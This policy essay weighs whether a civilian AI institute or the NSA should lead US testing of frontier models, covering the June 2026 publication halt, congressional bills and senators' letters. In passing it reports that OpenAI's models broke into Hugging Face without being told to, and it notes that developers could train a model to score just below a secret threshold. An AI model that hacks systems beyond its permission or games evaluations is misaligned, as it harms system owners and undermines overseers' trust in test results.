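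## Should a civilian institute or an intelligence agency lead?

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the US institute to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which retells the Journal's story, describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of that work the public sees. These are separate disputes, although people tend to argue about them together. Either a civilian institute or a spy agency could publish some of its results or keep them all secret.

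### What stopped in June and what continued

The instruction applied to public reports. The Journal's sources expected the institute to keep testing models and working with other agencies. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the institute was doing both, according to two people familiar with it.

It also tested Anthropic's safeguards around the time of the June export controls. Anthropic announced that the institute's researchers had tried both its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", according to The Daily Signal. The institute's publication list does not include a report of this test, so the only public account of the result comes from Anthropic itself.

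Public reports resumed on 17 July with NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese open-weight model, which the institute had finished assessing on 8 July. On 23 July the institute and its British counterpart released their joint report on Kimi K3, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 came later. By early December NIST had also listed two pieces of guidance from the institute. One covers handling incidents during training and testing, and the other is a draft on measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

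All three assessments since June are of Chinese models. American models appear in them only for comparison, and the text of CAISI's joint report on Kimi K3 gives a single average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. Officials have not said whether they lifted the halt in July or had always meant it only for American models.

The halt may have changed less than the headlines suggested, because the institute was already publishing mostly about Chinese models. Its last listed report on pre-release testing of an American model dates from late 2024. But by May 2026 it had much more to publish, having completed more than 40 evaluations and signed agreements with three more American developers. The British institute has continued to report on American models, so Americans have to read its results to learn what a government found when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

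Some results still come out through partners. The halt apparently did not stop Scale from publishing DualChem, which it had worked on with the institute, in October. DualChem includes scores for leading models, and FedScoop says it is meant to help government agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry.

### The case for an intelligence agency

Few politicians in this argument want one body to do everything. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access to models useful for hacking and cyber defence. He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

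In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside government, or testing classified networks with it. Kosiba did not say which he meant, or whether any developer had yet given the agency an unreleased model.

The main argument for the NSA is that it already has what a classified hacking test needs: secret knowledge of software flaws and foreign hackers, cleared staff, and secure computers. The institute couldn't replicate the NSA's capabilities with the roughly $15 million that Transformer reports it has this year, which includes part of a loan from a government technology fund.

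According to The New York Times, as DiMolfetta recounts, the NSA has also been using a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. People who attack real networks with a model will notice abilities that do not show up on a simulated company network.

But this experience comes with a conflict of interest. An intelligence agency that finds a model useful for espionage may want to keep its best techniques secret, while the developer needs to know about them to block them. A civilian institute doesn't break into foreign networks, so it lacks this reason for secrecy.

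Another argument is that a detailed published report could show attackers which model to choose and which safeguards are weak. The Journal linked the June instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Keeping a threshold secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below it.

This is a good reason to withhold test questions and working attacks, but a weaker reason to withhold everything. Developers already advertise how capable their models are, so an overall score gives attackers little new information. The Kimi K3 report revealed that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. But anyone could learn this by trying the model, and network defenders needed to know it before the weights came out.

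Under the order, the NSA shares responsibility for the hacking benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, but the NSA is likely to dominate in practice. CISA is in poor shape to provide the safeguard against a purely secret process that shared responsibility seems to offer. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the administration has forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million, and that the agency has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The Treasury has never specialised in testing software.

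### The case for a civilian institute

Supporters of the institute usually cite its relations with companies first. OpenAI called for the government to strengthen it the week before the halt became public, according to Gizmodo. Transformer credits the institute with some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI.

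A developer may be more comfortable giving an unreleased model, with its safeguards removed, to measurement scientists than to an agency that breaks into computers. The developer's foreign customers may also prefer that it work with the scientists. But companies do trust the NSA with some information. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in current cryptography, they told both the NSA and the institute.

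The next argument is that openness improves testing, because researchers who can read a test can find its mistakes, reuse it and build a better one. NIST also does unclassified work of this kind outside the institute. In July it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas using data not available elsewhere, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

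Speculation can spread when there is no official public account, as it did in June. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had got into nearly all of the government's secret networks within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. Defense One (2026) reports that the remark set off a wave of speculation online. The Economist's defence editor then wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a red-teaming exercise on internal networks. Both accounts leave out how well defended the networks were and what access the model had at the start. The British institute's reports routinely include such details about its own tests.

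Civilian testers can also study dangers outside an intelligence agency's responsibilities. The order covers how well a model can hack, but a test of that skill does not show whether the model will hack without being told to, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. An institute with a broad remit can study both.

But a civilian institute can also stop reporting on a subject. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the US institute to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained to the commerce secretary on 13 August that the institute had reportedly stopped publishing such findings. He asked why officials had blocked its reports and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all.

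A civilian department does not guarantee an open process either. Commerce imposed the June export controls on Anthropic for reasons it did not publish at the time. The institute is part of Commerce, yet Transformer found that it was only peripherally involved. Its then director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the decision came out of a struggle among cabinet members, White House advisers and business leaders. Some lawmakers also worry that a department whose mission is economic growth will be reluctant to act on bad news about a leading American product.

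### What the senators asked for

Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Budd, 2026). He did not object to the NSA's new role and called its cybersecurity expertise "world-class". He wanted the NSA and the institute to work together and asked the administration to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible".

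Budd argued that open findings help researchers and evaluation companies outside government, and that the institute had earned the trust of the leading AI developers. He also pointed out that the institute had warned American businesses against unsafe Chinese products through its public work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

Three weeks later the institute published its assessment of GLM-5.2. This addressed Budd's point about Chinese models, though his letter may or may not have prompted it. It did not address his more general point, because outside researchers can learn as much from a careful test of an American model as from a test of a Chinese one. His phrase "to the extent possible" also leaves officials free to decide how much is possible.

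Five Democratic U.S. senators sent a longer letter on 3 August 2026 to six senior officials, including Cairncross, Kratsios and the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce. The signatories were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. They asked nine questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

Their main complaint was that nobody could predict what the government would do. They cited the export controls imposed on Anthropic in June and OpenAI's decision to limit access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. Besides their questions about standards, decision-makers, independent experts and appeals, they asked how officials distinguish an ability that creates unacceptable risk from an isolated jailbreak or a flaw the developer can fix. They also asked what law allows officials to threaten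 export controls when asking a developer, even informally, to change a model.

Informal requests matter even under a voluntary scheme. If a developer changes its model because an official hinted at export controls, there may be no document for a court, Congress or the public to examine. The senators therefore also asked how the government records such requests.

They also argued that unpredictable rules help Chinese developers. They wrote that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the Anthropic suspension, and that the company OpenAI's models had hacked turned to a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. The second example is more convincing because the refusal gave the company a practical reason to use another model, while a share price can double for many reasons.

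None of the offices immediately responded to CyberScoop, according to its article *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*. The White House official who announced the finished hacking tests on the day of the letter did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results, according to Rozen. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted on 8 September, after the senators' deadline, that the White House had not disclosed the framework's contents or who had reviewed it.

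The companies have seen more of the draft framework than the senators have. Three of them edited it in late July, according to Fortune (2026), citing Politico, and the White House said it was also consulting "many more" companies. Consulting developers is sensible because they know what is practical, but if they are the only outsiders who see the rules, nobody independent can judge whether their edits made the tests better or just easier to pass.

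In *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), Gillibrand calls for a law that sets clear rules instead of "constantly changing dictates from the White House". The letter takes no position on whether the NSA or the institute should lead, and Warner, who signed it, had already introduced a bill that would give the NSA more power.

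### Who checks the NSA's judgement?

In October the Federation of American Scientists published the most specific criticism of the order so far, by Mingyan Liu. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and judges models against it, with no check by outside experts.

Liu proposes that federally funded research centres carry out the assessments, and the defence department would appoint the assessors. The candidates are MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a security centre run by the non-profit MITRE, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, under which outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies use them.

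The decision matters even though the order lets nobody ban a model, because "covered" status determines which models the government asks to see for up to 30 days, and a developer with a launch date will care about that. An extra step could take up some of the 30 days, though Liu considers this manageable. The centres could also avoid losing testing time by reviewing the benchmark before any model arrives.

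A harder problem is that the centres would be independent of the AI companies but not of the government. The NSA belongs to the defence department, which would choose the assessors and pays for much of their other work. A centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract. Congress could reduce this risk by having a different department choose the assessors, or by having the assessors report to the intelligence committees as well.

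The order gives no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive a covered model early, so a small power company can't tell whether it qualifies or why a competitor did. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. This would be an easy change, because the criteria need not reveal anything about the secret test. It would give a civilian agency a useful role, but it would not resolve the senators' question about appeals.

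### Putting the institute into law

The commerce secretary created the institute in its present form, and a successor could abolish it. Several bills would change that, but they differ in whom they would put in charge.

| Proposal | Who would lead | Latest step on record |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | The civilian institute, which would also license private auditors | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026; not introduced by July |
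| AI Security and Innovation Act | The civilian institute, inside NIST and under a new name | House science committee approved it on 25 June 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | The civilian institute | Senate bill with two sponsors from each party |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private assessors, who would examine developers' safety plans | Text dated 22 July 2026 |
| Secure AI Development Act | The NSA, with a risk board based at NIST | Introduced in the Senate in July 2026 |

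Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its two-year term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Great American AI Act is the most ambitious of the civilian proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft two days after Trump signed his order. The bill would establish the institute in law and give it $100 million a year, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The institute could also hire technical experts at salaries above the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One section would move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and let it license the organisations that audit AI developers. Developers would need an auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice.

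The draft met opposition for other reasons. Unions, safety groups and many Democrats opposed its three-year override of state laws on the development of AI models, while some Republicans thought its regulation would hold back innovation. By July, Transformer considered the draft all but dead for this Congress, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

One of those parts is the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), under which licensed private organisations would assess the safety frameworks, governance and risk monitoring of very large developers. These independent assessments would cover the companies, but Liu objects that the government's own test lacks independent review.

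The AI Security and Innovation Act has made more progress. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law.

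Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient", and it is less than the $27 million NIST requested for the institute for 2027. He offered amendments to raise the figure to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire, but withdrew both. According to Transformer, House rules prevented the committee from going above $20 million. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed the energy, defence and state departments as possible hosts. Moving it to the energy department would bring it closer to the weapons laboratories and their supercomputers.

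A law would protect the institute from being abolished by press release, and the stability might make it easier to recruit staff. It would do less to prevent a repeat of the June halt, since another cyber director could order a pause unless Congress also gave the institute a duty to publish. The Act provides for voluntary, confidential evaluations and shields what developers share from public disclosure, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*. Companies would probably share more, but Budd might get fewer public findings than he hoped for. A law also wouldn't oblige decision-makers to consider the institute's test results, which they largely ignored in June.

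In the Senate, the Future of AI Innovation Act would also give the institute a basis in law. Its rules on who pays outside fellows and contractors address the separate concern that a civilian institute may depend too much on people with ties to AI companies. None of these civilian bills would by itself take the classified hacking test away from the NSA.

Warner's bill would make the NSA's role permanent and compulsory. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reports that it would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment. Providers would have to give the NSA access at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) adds that the NSA's access would include the model's weights, and that a company that failed to comply would be fined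 at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

This would settle several questions in the senators' letter. Every developer would face the same deadline under a public law, and none could gain an advantage by refusing. The risk board at NIST would give civilians a formal role in the system. But a tester needs more outside checking when companies cannot refuse it, and Liu's objection would still apply to any decisions the NSA makes in secret. A fine of $100,000 a day is also small for a company that takes in billions of dollars a quarter.

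In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for a law that would give the federal government a role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Members of both parties therefore want Congress to act, but they have not agreed which agency should do the testing or how much to spend.

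### Dividing the work by risk

Congress or the president could also assign each danger to the agency that knows most about it. The NSA would lead on hacking and cryptography, the energy department on nuclear weapons, and the institute on models that act against their users' wishes. The institute, the weapons laboratories and a health agency could share responsibility for biological and chemical risks. Biden's 2024 memorandum did something similar, and the June order covers only hacking, so it leaves room for this arrangement.

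This answers the argument from expertise without putting an intelligence agency in charge of biology. It also addresses a complaint from some officials, who told the Journal that the order was giving a new group work the institute already did. If the institute no longer had to lead on hacking, its small staff could spend more time on dangers that nobody else tests for.

A single model can pose risks that different agencies test for. An agent that can plan a cyberattack may also be able to order laboratory supplies, and it may do either without permission. If each agency checks only for its own risk, they might all clear a model and miss a danger that spans two of those risks. One body therefore needs to review the results together and serve as the developer's single contact. The institute is already industry's official contact for testing, so it could do both if the other agencies had to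 send it their results, as Biden's memorandum required.

Dividing responsibility by risk also would not reduce the secrecy within each field. The NSA would still set and apply its own standard for hacking, and the energy department would do the same for nuclear weapons.

### Public summaries with secret annexes

The five senators asked for an open reply, with anything sensitive in a classified annex. Reports on model tests could take the same form. For each covered model, the open part could state which version the agencies tested, whether its safeguards were on, how it compared with earlier models and what network defenders should do first. The annex would contain the test questions, the software flaws and the foreign hacking methods that the testers had copied.

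The joint report on Kimi K3 is already close to what the open half would be. It describes the tasks, the number of attempts, the computing limit and the ways in which a simulated network is easier than a real one, without publishing an attack. Government testers could write the same kind of summary about an American model, although the developer would need time to fix any weakness first. A fixed delay of, say, 30 days after release would give the developer that time and stop officials from postponing bad news indefinitely.

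The summaries could still reveal roughly where the secret threshold lies. If the government announced which models were covered, outsiders could estimate the threshold by comparing those models' public scores. The government could avoid this by publishing its findings without saying which models were covered.

Public summaries would give Budd most of what he wanted and answer some of the senators' questions about standards. They would not satisfy Liu, because the officials who wrote the annex would also decide what to leave out of the summary. Reviewers with clearances and no stake in the result, such as staff from one of Liu's research centres or the intelligence committees, would have to read both documents and confirm that the summary is fair.
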